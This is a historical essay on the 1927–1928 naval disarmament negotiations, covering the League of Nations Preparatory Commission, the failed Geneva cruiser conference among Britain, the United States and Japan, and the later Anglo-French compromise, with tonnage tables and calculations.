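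The experts met again in August and had made little progress by early September. Admiral Jones agreed with a Swedish delegate who complained that they were "a body of technical experts working under purely political instructions". Because of those instructions, the July vote showed which governments preferred total tonnage but was poor evidence that it was technically the better measure.

### The British and French drafts

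The commission's third session ran from 21 March to 26 April 1927, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the third session of the commission held at Geneva* (1927). Britain and France each presented a complete draft convention. The British had given theirs to the French a few days early, because parts of it had already appeared in the French press.

Cecil wanted limits on total tonnage and on the number, size and guns of ships in each category, which required a naval table with several figures for each state. Under these limits, a state that built fewer cruisers than it was allowed could not build submarines instead.

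The French draft gave each state a total tonnage to divide as it chose among ship types, such as cruisers and submarines. But it separated ships for home defence from ships for the colonies, so a submarine defending Brest would count in a different part of the table from one defending Saigon. Because ships can move, this division would have been much harder to check than one based on size or guns.

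The British table would also have taken longer to fill in. Britain described five ship types in 1927, so each state would have needed six figures of its own, one for total tonnage and one for the number of ships of each type. Limits on size and guns could have been the same for every state. The French table needed only two figures per state, one for home defence and one for the colonies. Nineteen states would therefore have had to negotiate 114 figures under the British draft and 38 under the French one.

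The commission then went through the subjects one by one in what it called a first reading. Just before the naval debate, Gibson cabled Washington that the pace ruled out careful work or "any effort at negotiation or compromise". *Discussion at Geneva* reported that a few days later the commission limited its sittings to three hours a day, which left the afternoons free for private talks.

### The Swedish suggestion

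Sweden proposed the first compromise on 6 April. According to *Complexities Revealed*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, every state would have a limit on its total tonnage, the great powers would also have limits by category, and all states would publish their naval programmes in advance.

This would have suited Sweden well, because its small navy could choose its own ships while knowing what the large navies could build. But France and Italy, as great powers, would have had to accept categories, so the Swedish plan gave Britain what it wanted on the main point. It gave France only the assurance that smaller states would not have to accept categories.

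Even so, the suggestion seems to have improved the mood. Paul-Boncour promised to submit it to his government, and the commission adjourned. Publishing programmes was the most useful part for him, because it gave him a way to answer Cecil's complaint about surprise without giving up the right to choose.

### The French compromise

France then offered a compromise under which each state would have a total tonnage, declare how it divided that total among ship types, and be free to change the division after giving the League a year's notice.

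In the notation used earlier, a state with a total of T would declare an amount dᵢ for each type of ship, with the amounts adding up to T:

Σ dᵢ = T, and xᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i

At any given moment the French compromise worked like the category rule, but after a year's notice a state could replace its declared amounts with any others that added up to the same total. The compromise limited only how soon a state could move tonnage between categories, whereas a 10 per cent transfer clause limits how much it can move. The commission combined the two limits in the League of Nations draft of 1930, which included a period of notice and a maximum for each category.

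Suppose the hypothetical navy declares 150,000 tons of cruisers, 100,000 of destroyers and 50,000 of submarines. It later announces that it will transfer 30,000 tons from cruisers to submarines. A year after that, it can start building 30 more submarines, provided it scraps three cruisers or does not replace them. It could also transfer 100,000 tons, which would give it 150,000 tons of submarines and 50,000 of cruisers. The notice period would still be one year, although the building would take longer.

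| Proposal | Limits for each state | What a state could change |
|---|---|---|
| British draft | Total tonnage, and the number, size and guns of ships in each category | Nothing between categories |
| French draft | Total tonnage, with home and colonial fleets separate | The division among ship types |
| Swedish suggestion | Total tonnage for all, and category tonnages for the great powers | The division among ship types, for smaller states only |
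| French compromise | Total tonnage, with a declared division among ship types | The declared division, after a year's notice |

France had moved a long way towards the British form of limitation. Both governments now wanted a tonnage figure for the whole fleet and one for each type of ship. They still disagreed mainly about whether a state could change its category figures on its own authority. Britain also wanted limits on the number and size of ships, which the French compromise did not rule out.

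### Why Britain and Italy objected

Cecil rejected the French proposals on 12 April. He feared that they would endanger the Washington settlement and renew competition, and he told the commission that Britain felt obliged to keep to the categories in its own draft. According to the Auckland Star, he added that Britain had special responsibilities in naval questions and would be false to them if it accepted a system that did not give real security.

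These objections to the compromise are weak, because Britain's continued support for its own draft shows only that it had not changed its mind. The appeal to real security is stronger if it means that a ceiling is worthless when a state can raise it a year after accepting it.

Britain also had a tactical reason to refuse. The naval conference that Coolidge had proposed was due to open in June with only Britain, the United States and Japan, all of which favoured categories. The Evening Star, another New Zealand newspaper, carried a report by the *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent that the British government expected more from this smaller conference than from endless debates in which powers without navies would solemnly record their votes, which had also been the complaint in 1926. Britain had little reason to give up categories in April to satisfy France if it could get them in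 June from the two navies that mattered most to it.

Cecil seems to have wanted the commission to succeed, but he got little help from the Admiralty. In a letter to Chamberlain, he accused Bridgeman, the First Lord, of "malevolent neutrality" and wrote that Bridgeman had said in private that he would be glad to see the negotiations end. Cecil had a motive to blame someone else for his own lack of success. Still, the charge is consistent with Bridgeman's fear that the Geneva discussions would produce little of value and might harm the June conference.

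Italy's stated objection was to separating home and colonial fleets, not to limiting tonnage by total or by category. The Evening Star reported that Paul-Boncour dropped the separation the day after de Marinis objected to it. This removed Italy's stated reason for refusing, but the British objection remained.

Neither concession could meet Italy's wider demand for the same tonnage as any other continental power. The commission was drafting tables with blank spaces, and equality with France depended on the numbers a later conference would write in. A declared division of tonnage by ship type might even have made the issue more awkward for Italy by showing exactly where the French planned to be stronger, though De Marinis did not give that as his reason.

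On 13 April the commission gave up hope of a naval agreement and decided to take a week's break before finishing a report on where the governments agreed and disagreed.

### What the first reading left open

The governments had moved closer on some subjects, although the convention still had no agreed rule for ships.

| Subject | Position by the end of April 1927 |
|---|---|
| Warships | No agreement on whether category figures should be fixed |
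| Naval and air personnel | Britain accepted limits, on conditions |
| Spending | States would report their planned spending; Britain opposed limits on budgets |
| Army reserves | France refused to limit them |
| Supervision | France wanted it; Britain and the United States refused |

Britain made its concession on personnel conditional on agreement by all parties and left the decision about the Dominions' forces to the Dominions. The first condition mattered because on 7 April the American Secretary of State, Kellogg (1927), had cabled Gibson that the US Navy Department did not accept the principle of limiting naval personnel.

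The agreement on spending came from a motion by Cecil. According to *Discussion at Geneva*, each state would send the League a statement of its proposed spending on land, naval and air armaments for the current financial year, and a financial committee would work out the form of the tables in June. Fanning describes the final compromise as a limited exchange of information "without participation of the League", which is hard to reconcile with sending statements to the League. He may mean that the League would have no power to act on them.

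In his official report, which The Spectator (1927) quoted in August, Cecil wrote that even the naval differences could "scarcely be considered irreconcilable". The French compromise supports his view, since its limit on transfers would have partly met the British objection. But the governments also disagreed about supervision and army reserves, and either dispute could block a naval agreement.

### Supervision

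France had asked for international supervision since the summer of 1926. The idea horrified the Americans that summer, and Roberts could not understand why the French fought so hard for something that Britain and the United States both opposed. Gibson reported in March 1927 that the French draft still provided for supervision and control on signatory states' territory. The draft also proposed a Permanent Disarmament Commission, which Paul-Boncour said he had included only to suit the Americans, who were outside the League. Otherwise, he said, he would have used the League's existing bodies.

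The gesture did not help, because the Americans objected to supervision no matter who carried it out. Gibson wanted to tell the commission that attempts to "control, direct or spy" would create mistrust, and that a treaty should state the limits and leave governments to keep them in good faith. If League members wanted supervision among themselves, they could put it in a separate protocol. Kellogg had repeatedly told him not to propose two agreements, for fear that people would call it an American plan, so Gibson hoped another delegation would suggest it.

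Following his instructions, Gibson planned to say that the United States would accept no obligation to the League "for information or otherwise". The French compromise required a state to notify the League a year before it changed the division of its tonnage, so even if Britain had accepted it, the United States would have had to refuse or ask for a different recipient. This was easy to fix, since a state could notify the other governments directly, and the 1930 draft provided for that as well as notice to the League. But in April 1927 the dispute about the League's authority made the compromise harder for the United States to accept, even though it had no objection to publishing its building plans.

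Fanning reports that Gibson thought the session might have achieved more if the French had not insisted on international control. Gibson had feared from the start that the other delegations would make the United States the scapegoat, so he had an interest in blaming France. French insistence on control also does not explain why Cecil rejected the tonnage compromise.

### Army reserves

France and Britain each wanted to limit the reserves that mattered most to the other. France relied on conscription, so it had many trained men in civilian life. According to The Spectator, the French argued that these men were not strictly soldiers and that no government could promise to leave them at home if an enemy attacked. The French draft limited naval reserves, but the British draft did not, because the Admiralty wanted to be free to assign men in a crisis.

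France could conceivably have accepted some limit on army reserves in return for a British concession on ships or sailors. Briand's principle that land, sea and air forces belonged together would have allowed such a trade, but it also meant that a deadlock over armies could hold up an agreement on navies. The Spectator reported that all the states bordering Russia were refusing to reduce their forces until Russia promised to reduce its own. The Soviet Union was not yet taking part in the commission, so if France insisted on settling everything together, a limit on British cruisers might have to wait until the Soviet Union promised to reduce the Red Army.

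## Why did the 1927 Geneva Naval Conference fail over cruisers?

On 20 June 1927, eight weeks after the Preparatory Commission finished its first reading, Britain, the United States and Japan opened their own naval conference in Geneva. All three had defended limits by ship type against France, which did not take part. If the dispute over total tonnage had been the only obstacle, they should have agreed quickly. According to Fanning, Cecil, who represented Britain alongside Bridgeman, predicted success in three weeks. The conference lasted more than six weeks and ended on 4 August without a treaty.

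### Why Coolidge called the conference and two powers stayed away

Coolidge wanted to apply the Washington ratio of 5:5:3 to every type of warship, and above all to win parity with the Royal Navy. He may also have had domestic reasons for calling the conference. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, quotes a memorandum that Ronald Campbell, a British Foreign Office official, wrote two days after the invitation. Campbell thought the president would soon have to decide whether to build cruisers, and that a conference would help him whatever its outcome. An agreed ratio for cruisers would silence the supporters of a big navy, and if the powers failed to agree, "the case for building is unassailable".

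Campbell was a sceptical foreign official, so his view is weak evidence of what Coolidge intended. But he was right that an American president who failed at Geneva could still build ships, so Coolidge had little reason to make a painful concession at the conference.

Campbell advised the British government not to accept Coolidge's invitation unless the Admiralty was ready to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers. The Admiralty was not ready, but it had its own plan and had been secretly preparing a naval conference in London. A few ministers were still considering the idea of a London conference when the invitation arrived. Britain accepted mainly because Geneva gave the Admiralty somewhere to present its plan.

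Beyond the principles in Briand's reply, France specifically feared that a second conference would force it to accept equality with Italy in smaller ships, as the Washington Conference had in battleships. According to Szudarek, the French foreign ministry, admiralty and naval staff all opposed taking part. In March the State Department still hoped that France would be represented "in some manner" so that it could follow the talks. France eventually sent an information mission, and Italy followed its example by sending unofficial observers.

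Until then, the Admiralty had made its own participation conditional on that of France and Italy. It now asked only for a treaty clause allowing revision if either country built up its navy. The absence of France and Italy also gave the Americans an argument against discussing smaller battleships, which Britain hoped would save it a good deal of money.

### What the three governments proposed

Gibson and Admiral Jones, the American delegates, proposed a tonnage ceiling for each type of ship. Bridgeman proposed limits on the size and guns of individual ships, with a ratio only for the largest cruisers. The Japanese delegation, under Admiral Saito, wanted all three navies to stop adding to their programmes.

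| Type | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | 250,000–300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain; 150,000–180,000 for Japan | 5:5:3 for 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns; later cruisers limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns | No new programmes; future building within a total for each navy |
| Destroyers | 200,000–250,000 tons each; 120,000–150,000 for Japan | At most 1,400 tons, or 1,750 for flotilla leaders; 5-inch guns | The same |
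| Submarines | 60,000–90,000 tons each; 36,000–54,000 for Japan | A limit on numbers; at most 1,600 tons for large boats and 600 for small ones; 5-inch guns | The same |

The British column has no total tonnage for cruisers. In May, Bridgeman had told the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body of ministers and service chiefs that advised the Cabinet, that the Admiralty must resist a limit on total cruiser tonnage. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the navy, also wanted no limit on the number of small cruisers, but the committee allowed the delegates to accept a limit on their number if they had to.

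Destroyers and submarines caused little disagreement. On 8 July, Fanning reports, the technical committee agreed on a maximum of 1,500 tons for a destroyer, 1,850 for a flotilla leader (a larger destroyer with extra equipment) and 1,800 for a submarine, all with guns of no more than 5 inches. It also agreed on lifetimes of 16 years for destroyers and 13 for submarines, the same figures as in the League of Nations draft of 1930. Britain wanted 221,600 tons of destroyers, which was within the American range. The Americans and Japanese would not name their figures until the conference had agreed on cruisers.

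### Why seventy?

On 28 June the British told the other delegations that they needed 70 cruisers, 15 of 10,000 tons and 55 smaller. The Naval Staff had worked out this total in April by allowing five cruisers for every three battleships, which gave 25 to work with the battle fleet, and adding 45 to protect trade. By the same method it assigned the United States 25 cruisers for its fleet and 22 for trade, and Japan 15 and 6.

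Admiral Jellicoe, who represented New Zealand, defended the British figure in public on 14 July. He said that about 12 of the 45 trade cruisers would be refitting or refuelling at any moment, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. A raider could then attack 1,250 miles from the nearest cruiser, which would take fifty hours to arrive at 25 knots.

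Jellicoe also admitted that no number of cruisers could keep raiders away from every port. Fanning takes this to mean that Jellicoe had proved the opposite of what he intended, since 70 cruisers would be inadequate too. That is a little unfair, because twice as many patrols would catch a raider sooner and reduce merchant losses, even if they could not prevent them all. But nothing in Jellicoe's argument justifies stopping at 70 rather than building more.

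In February 1927 Britain had 48 cruisers in service, 14 under construction and 9 more projected, a total of 71 and almost exactly the 70 the Admiralty asked for. The match proves little, because Britain would have retired some of the older ships before the last of the new ones entered service. Still, it fits Fanning's suspicion that the Admiralty asked for the most it thought Parliament would pay for. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, did not believe that 70 was the minimum for safety, although he opposed the Americans more fiercely than almost any other minister.

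### The cruiser arithmetic

The American opening offer allowed at most 300,000 tons of cruisers. That was enough for 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons each, which was roughly how the United States wanted to build. If Britain divided the same tonnage among 70 ships, each could displace only 4,286 tons.

But the British did not want 70 ships of equal size. If 15 displaced 10,000 tons each, the other 55 would have to share the remaining 150,000 tons, or 2,727 tons each. The American proposal defined a cruiser as a ship of 3,000 to 10,000 tons, so these smaller ships would have counted as destroyers.

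On 5 July the Americans raised their figure to 400,000 tons, the most the General Board would accept. The last row of the table shows the British plan with every small cruiser at its maximum of 7,500 tons.

| Cruiser total (tons) | Number of 10,000-ton ships | Average size of 70 ships (tons) | Size of 55 small ships alongside 15 large ones (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 30 | 4,286 | 2,727 |
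| 400,000 | 40 | 5,714 | 4,545 |
| 562,500 | 56 | 8,036 | 7,500 |

The British delegates gave a cruiser figure of about 600,000 tons, and Fanning gives 607,950. The figure dismayed the Americans, who had come to reduce navies and knew that Britain had only about 380,000 tons of cruisers built or under construction.

At 400,000 tons Britain could still have had 70 cruisers, but it would have had to keep building small ones, about the size of those it had, while the United States built ships more than twice as large with much heavier guns. The 48 British cruisers in service averaged just under 5,000 tons, not much more than the 4,545 in the table. Replacing small cruisers with larger ones would have reduced the number Britain could have. Admiral Madden, who succeeded Beatty at the end of July, calculated that with 12 large cruisers and the rest at 8,000 tons, Britain could have only 47.

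Most of that loss would have fallen on the trade routes. If 25 of the 47 cruisers still went with the battle fleet, 22 would remain to protect trade instead of 45. If the same share of those were in dockyards, about 16 would be at sea, or one for every 5,000 miles of route. Forty-seven was also the number the British Naval Staff had judged right for the United States in April.

The gap in total tonnage was narrower than the opening positions suggest. At a private meeting before 14 July, Cecil proposed limiting cruisers to 400,000 tons until 1931. He and Bridgeman said Britain could accept this, but would need at least 465,000 tons under a treaty lasting until 1936. The difference was equivalent to six and a half 10,000-ton cruisers. Britain could nearly have fitted its 70 cruisers into 465,000 tons if everyone had agreed to build small ones, since twelve ships of 10,000 tons and 58 of 6,000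 would take 468,000 tons.

### The quarrel over one total, inside one category

The United States had told France that a treaty should limit each type of ship separately, but in the cruiser negotiations it wanted a single total that it could divide largely as it liked. In its offer of 5 July, it reserved the right to build 25 cruisers of 10,000 tons each, which would use 250,000 of its 400,000 tons. It also wanted 8-inch guns on whatever it built with the remaining 150,000 tons.

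In the notation used earlier, if L is the tonnage of large cruisers and S the tonnage of small ones, the American rule was:

L + S ≤ 400,000, with L ≤ 250,000

The British wanted to divide cruisers into two classes. A treaty would fix the number of 10,000-ton ships, at first 15 and later 12. All other new cruisers would have a maximum size and carry guns no larger than 6 inches, but each navy could build as many as it wanted. On 6 July the Cabinet confirmed that it would not accept a limit on the smaller class.

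The British proposal was not a full category rule, because it limited large cruisers but set no ceiling on small ones. It followed the Washington treaty but moved the line between limited and unlimited ships down from the battleship to the large cruiser. Kellogg, the US secretary of state, told a British diplomat that his government would never accept a limit on one class of cruiser without a limit on the other.

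The Americans wanted large ships for their range, because they had few bases where a cruiser could refuel. Chamberlain replied that a 7,500-ton cruiser could travel 7,000 to 8,000 miles at cruising speed, and that the American experts at Geneva had never argued that this range was too short.

American objections to a 6-inch gun limit were harder to answer. Britain had several dozen merchant ships that could mount 6-inch guns in wartime. If a treaty held new cruisers to that size, the converted merchant ships could match their guns, though not their armour. With 8-inch guns, American cruisers would outgun them.

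The British had an equally practical reason to want the limit, because small cruisers with 6-inch guns suited Britain only if other navies built them too. American freedom to build larger ships would therefore have determined what Britain could safely build, just as French freedom to build submarines would have affected how many destroyers Britain needed.

Bridgeman said that the American offer forced Britain either to match the American large cruisers and have too few ships to protect its food supplies, or to keep the number of ships it needed and be inferior in fighting power. His complaint about the 25 large cruisers was weaker than it looked, because in April the Naval Staff's own rule of five cruisers for every three battleships had allotted 25 large cruisers to each fleet. The Admiralty had since decided that it would rather have fewer, provided that the Americans did too.

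### Attempts at a settlement

The delegates tried several ways of writing the limit. Every plan in the table sets the same figures for Britain and the United States.

| Date | Who proposed it | Tonnage for Britain and the United States each | 10,000-ton cruisers each | Other new cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | United States | 400,000 for cruisers | 25 | 8-inch guns |
| 8 July | Japan | 450,000 for cruisers and destroyers | Not specified | Not specified |
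| 12 July | Junior delegates of all three | 550,000 for cruisers and destroyers | 12 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |
| 17 July | Britain and Japan | 500,000 for cruisers and destroyers | 12 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |
| 28 July | Britain | 590,000 for cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 12 | 6,000 tons, 6-inch guns |

The Japanese were the first to suggest a joint ceiling for cruisers and destroyers. Britain could then have more cruisers by economising on destroyers, and the agreement would not have to state a cruiser total that the Americans disliked. But a ceiling of 450,000 tons was too low for Britain. The destroyers it wanted would take up 221,600 tons, leaving 228,400 tons for cruisers, or 3,263 tons for each of 70 ships.

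The junior delegates, who included a diplomat and a naval captain from each country, raised the joint ceiling to 550,000 tons. They also let each navy keep another 20 per cent in ships past their normal retirement age. Bridgeman calculated that this would allow Britain 12 large cruisers, 60 small ones and 14 destroyer squadrons, enough until 1936 and for some years after. The next day the Americans objected to limiting new cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. The Japanese thought the totals too high.

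At the public session on 14 July, Gibson said that if Britain and Japan could find a basis they both accepted, he felt sure the Americans could complete the agreement. Three days later they had one, which lowered the joint ceiling to 500,000 tons, raised the allowance for old ships to 25 per cent and gave Japan 325,000 tons, a ratio of 5 to 3.25. Campbell, now secretary of the British delegation, wrote that the plan seemed to give Britain everything it wanted.

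The American delegates advised Washington to reject the proposal. They disliked the higher Japanese ratio and the limit on guns, and they thought the allowance for older ships favoured Britain and Japan. Those two countries' older ships were fairly new, whereas Congress had authorised no auxiliary vessels between 1904 and 1916. This last objection was reasonable, but a different percentage could have dealt with it. The size of the main ceiling was hardly a problem, because the Americans' own opening figures for cruisers and destroyers added up to between 450,000 and 550,000 tons.

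### The British Cabinet divides

Meanwhile the plan had met opposition in London. The dispute began at the end of June, when Bridgeman told Gibson and the American press that Britain did not contest parity. Beatty told the Cabinet that Bridgeman had meant parity in the battle fleet, and that the principle did not apply to cruisers for protecting trade. Churchill argued that there could be no real parity between "a Power whose navy is its life" and one that wanted a navy for prestige.

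On 4 July the Cabinet nevertheless instructed the British ambassador in Washington to repeat Bridgeman's assurance that Britain would build the cruisers it needed but would not require the United States to have fewer. This gave the Americans equality by leaving both countries free to build, although the conference was meant to limit navies. Chamberlain saw the danger that if the Americans built 70 cruisers for prestige, Japan would ask for more, and the Admiralty would then decide that 70 were too few for Britain.

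A committee of ministers disliked the idea of writing equality in small cruisers into a treaty. On 15 July it told the delegates that Britain could not accept a permanent tonnage limit for all classes, whether set separately for each class or as a combined total. Two days later Bridgeman and Cecil agreed with the Japanese on a combined limit, but only until the end of 1936. On 19 July the committee called them home.

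Both were indignant. Cecil had pointed out that Britain could hardly tell the Americans it would limit large cruisers, which might inconvenience Britain, but not small ones, because the small ones mattered to it.

The ministers eventually accepted a revised version of the Anglo-Japanese plan, and the argument moved to gun size and the treaty's end date. Beatty explained that if the treaty ended in 1931, other navies could then start building 8-inch cruisers, which would outclass all the 6-inch ships Britain had built since 1927. Britain would therefore have to choose between a treaty lasting until 1936 with 6-inch guns and a shorter one that let everyone build 8-inch guns, at greater cost.

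On 26 July, ten ministers voted to insist on the long treaty and the smaller gun. Six, including Bridgeman, Cecil and Chamberlain, wanted to let the delegates accept the short treaty and the larger gun as a last resort. The majority knew that the Americans might refuse and the talks might fail. Cecil asked the Cabinet to record that he might resign if the conference broke down over 6-inch guns.

The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had sailed for Canada three days before the vote.

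### From 28 July to 4 August

The plan that Bridgeman took back to Geneva put cruisers, destroyers and submarines under one ceiling of 590,000 tons, plus 25 per cent for old ships. Within that ceiling, each navy could have no more than 12 large cruisers, 90,000 tons of submarines and a fixed share of flotilla leaders. It could divide the remaining tonnage however it liked.

Apart from these sub-limits, Britain was now proposing the single total it had rejected when Paul-Boncour asked for it in April. It did so because a single total would let it build many small cruisers without asking the Americans to approve a specific number. Britain's choice between global and category limits had plainly depended on which ships it wanted.

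The Americans rejected the plan because of its limit on gun size, not because it covered three types together. Gibson said he had no authority to sign a treaty that limited new cruisers to guns smaller than 8 inches. Bridgeman asked London whether a gun between 6 and 7.5 inches might be a compromise. Beatty replied that a new type of gun would be inconvenient and would require larger, more expensive ships, and on 29 July the Cabinet refused to change its instructions.

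The Americans then proposed a clause that would let a signatory reopen the treaty if another country built in a way it disliked. The British suspected that the Americans would use the clause to get their own terms. Madden also disliked a British version of it, for the same reason Beatty had disliked a short treaty. If the Americans called a new conference and started building 8,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, much of Britain's spending on ships with 6-inch guns would be wasted.

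On 2 August the Japanese made a final proposal. Britain and Japan would build only the ships they had already approved until the end of 1931, and the United States would declare that it did not intend to exceed the British fleet. The 12–12–8 limit on large cruisers would remain, and smaller ones could displace up to 8,000 tons. The British Cabinet was willing to accept this with amendments, mostly because it wanted to stay on good terms with Japan.

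The next evening the Americans agreed to consider it only if Britain kept its cruisers within 400,000 tons. The British refused, which is puzzling because Cecil and Bridgeman had said in July that they could accept that figure until 1931. One explanation is that the Cabinet and the Admiralty had taken a harder line since then. Madden had also assumed new ships of 8,000 tons, much larger than most of the existing fleet, when he calculated that 400,000 tons meant 47 cruisers.

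On 4 August the British offered to sign the terms already agreed on for large cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the Americans would not sign anything that left out total cruiser tonnage. The delegates read their closing statements that afternoon. The conference ended without settling the dispute over the 8-inch gun, which had defeated the British plan, or the one over the 400,000-ton limit, which had defeated the Japanese plan.

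### Explanations of the failure

Historians have blamed incompatible needs, bad preparation, naval officers and British doubts about parity, and there is evidence for all four.

The American and British navies needed different ships, and these needs were hard to reconcile because the United States demanded equality in every type, while Britain demanded that nobody build many ships that could defeat its small cruisers. Different needs alone do not make an agreement impossible, and can even make one easier, because two countries that want different things do not have to compete for the same thing.

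The governments prepared poorly for the conference and held no preliminary talks. The Admiralty hoped to seize the initiative by surprising the Americans, as Hughes had surprised everyone at Washington in 1921, and Baldwin forbade Cecil to tell the American delegates about the plan in advance. Cecil complained soon after the conference opened that this secrecy had made the Americans suspicious. The Americans had also taken the Admiralty's friendly words to Jones in London as full consent to the 5:5:3 ratio.

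Bad preparation explains the ill feeling at the conference better than it explains the final refusals. Earlier talks would have prevented the shock of late June, when newspapers reported the figure of 600,000 tons. They might also have shown both governments that the conference was not worth calling. But by mid-July every delegation knew what the others wanted, and they still had three weeks to reach an agreement.

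The case for blaming the naval officers is strongest on the American side. Gibson drafted a cable suggesting 15 large cruisers, the British figure, instead of 25, but Jones and Rear Admiral Frank Schofield persuaded him not to send it. Schofield said privately that if the alternative was sacrificing national interests, "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". He also rewrote the cable about the Anglo-Japanese compromise, removing the arguments for concessions. Before the conference, Kellogg had suggested two classes of cruiser to the General Board, which ignored him.

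In London the division between naval officers and politicians was less clear. Beatty opposed most of the compromises, but the ten ministers who outvoted the other six were politicians, and Bridgeman, the Admiralty's own minister, was in the minority. Szudarek concludes that most British ministers thought a breakdown less harmful than accepting the American demands. Coolidge also supported his admirals, and wrote to Kellogg that he saw no reason to deviate from the American plan.

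British doubts about parity damaged the negotiations at an important moment. On 27 July, Chamberlain read a statement to Parliament warning that nominal equality in small cruisers would mean real inequality for Britain. When the British delegates returned to Geneva, they found the Americans less willing to compromise, which Bridgeman blamed partly on the statement and partly on the long interruption. Yet the plan he presented the next day gave the two countries equal tonnage, equal numbers of large cruisers and equal rights to build small ones. By then Britain had accepted parity for the life of the treaty, but not as a permanent principle.

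That distinction mattered less in the long run than the ministers thought. They refused a treaty to protect Britain's position at sea, but did not protect it for long. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, argues that the treaties of the period let Britain give up naval supremacy to the United States under the name of parity, with little friction and almost without noticing. He also says relations between the two countries were at their lowest in the aftermath of the failed conference.

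Fanning gives more weight to the political leaders. In 1921 the United States had a large battleship programme it could offer to cut, and President Harding badly wanted an agreement. In 1927 it had hardly any modern cruisers to give up. Coolidge was popular, the economy was booming, and he spent the summer in South Dakota. Baldwin was more occupied with unemployment and the House of Lords. This explains why nobody overruled the delegates to secure an agreement when they were close to one, although Baldwin's ministers did overrule the British delegates to prevent one.

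Fanning finds that William Shearer, a lobbyist hired by American shipbuilders, irritated the British but made little difference to the outcome, although the press preferred to blame him. Shearer spent the conference in Geneva supplying journalists with attacks on the British position. Cruiser orders could have been worth $54 million to the shipbuilders. Fanning's conclusion seems right, since the General Board had settled on its cruiser demands independently of Shearer.

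### How much did the form of the limit matter?

The delegates tried a ceiling for cruisers alone, a ceiling for cruisers and destroyers, a ceiling for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and a freeze on new programmes, but none of these produced a treaty. Some of the totals were acceptable or close to it. Even the British ceiling of 590,000 tons fell within the American opening figures for the three types, which added up to between 510,000 and 640,000 tons, although the 25 per cent allowance for old ships would have raised the British total to 737,500.

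The governments disagreed about which cruisers anyone could build, and a tonnage limit would not have settled that, whether it covered a whole fleet or one category of ship. The choice between global and category tonnage therefore does not explain most of the failure.

The form of the limits made the disagreement harder to solve in one respect, because every plan gave Britain and the United States the same figures. Under a single equal total for cruisers, Britain would have had to choose between more cruisers and stronger ones. Under equal ceilings for two classes, the Americans would have had half the large cruisers they wanted and a generous allowance of small ones, which they thought of little use. Unequal ceilings for the two classes would have suited both navies better, with more large ships for the United States and more small ones for Britain.

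In a letter to Chamberlain on 2 July, Cecil described a plan in which each government would state its building programme up to 1936, alongside a formal admission that the Americans were entitled to parity. The plan might leave the United States with considerably more large cruisers than Britain. Cecil had no great objection to that, but the British admirals would support the plan only if the Americans promised not to build more large cruisers than Britain. The powers adopted two cruiser classes in 1930.

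Cecil resigned from the government a few days after the conference ended. In Paris, Briand saw the failure as a chance to press the French proposals again at the Preparatory Commission.

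## How did the argument move towards limited transfer in 1928 and 1929?

In March 1928, Briand and Austen Chamberlain met to look for a way out of the deadlock, and Chamberlain mentioned some suggestions from the Admiralty. In 1927, Britain had rejected the French compromise, under which a state could redivide its total tonnage after a year's notice, but the Admiralty was now prepared to allow some transfer.

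*The Anglo-French Compromise on Arms Limitation, 1928* (Carlton, 1969) reproduces a list of the categories that a treaty would limit: battleships, aircraft carriers, cruisers of 7,000 to 10,000 tons, smaller surface ships, and submarines. Except for battleships and carriers, a state could transfer tonnage "from a higher to a lower category", but the treaty would cap the share of its total tonnage that could go into submarines.

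Tonnage could therefore move only from larger ships to smaller ones. The hypothetical navy of 300,000 tons could give up two large cruisers for 16 destroyers, but could not give up destroyers for large cruisers. This suited Britain, which wanted many small cruisers, better than the United States, which wanted large ones.

France did not accept the offer. In June a French naval officer made the simpler suggestion that the treaty leave out every surface ship with guns of 6 inches or less. Fanning connects the idea to merchant ships, which could carry guns of that size in wartime.

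The British agreed within weeks, partly because they feared that France would make a deal with the United States first. In March a French admiral had told them that the French and American positions were close. Chamberlain later recalled that a committee of ministers thought it "better to have one friend and so be two against two" than to face all the others alone. Lord Cushendun, Cecil's successor at the Preparatory Commission, warned that Washington would never accept the terms.

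### Four classes of ship

At the end of July the British and French governments sent the terms to Washington, Rome and Tokyo. The British version is in *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State*, and the French version is in *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*.

| Type of ship | Limit |
|---|---|
| Capital ships (above 10,000 tons, or with guns above 8 inches) | Washington limits, to be extended to other states |
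| Aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons | Washington limits, to be extended to other states |
| Surface ships of 10,000 tons or less, with guns above 6 inches and up to 8 | A maximum total tonnage common to all powers, and a figure for each power within it |
| Submarines above 600 tons | A maximum total tonnage common to all powers, and a figure for each power within it |
| Cruisers with guns of 6 inches or less, destroyers, submarines of 600 tons or less | None |

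In the notation used earlier, if Mᵢ is the common maximum for a type and dᵢ is the figure that a power declares for itself, the rule for heavy cruisers and large submarines was:

xᵢ ≤ dᵢ ≤ Mᵢ

There was no limit on a navy's total tonnage and no transfer between types. France had given up the single total it had wanted since 1926, and Britain had given up its demand for a ceiling on every type.

The common maximum would have restricted few navies, since it had to be high enough for whichever power wanted the most. The declared figures mattered more, because each power promised not to exceed its own while the convention lasted. In their notes, Chilton wrote that a power would declare its figure at the final conference, but Sartiges wrote that it would do so beforehand. A government that had to declare before it knew its rivals' figures would have good reason to choose a high one.

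### What Britain and France gained

The compromise would have left Britain free to build the ships it wanted most. At Geneva, Britain had asked for 15 large cruisers, 55 small ones of up to 7,500 tons, and 221,600 tons of destroyers. These came to as much as 784,100 tons, and the compromise would have limited only the 150,000 tons of large cruisers, or 19 per cent. The Americans had proposed 400,000 tons of cruisers, all with 8-inch guns if they chose, and 200,000 to 250,000 tons of destroyers. The compromise would have limited 62 to 67 per cent of that fleet.

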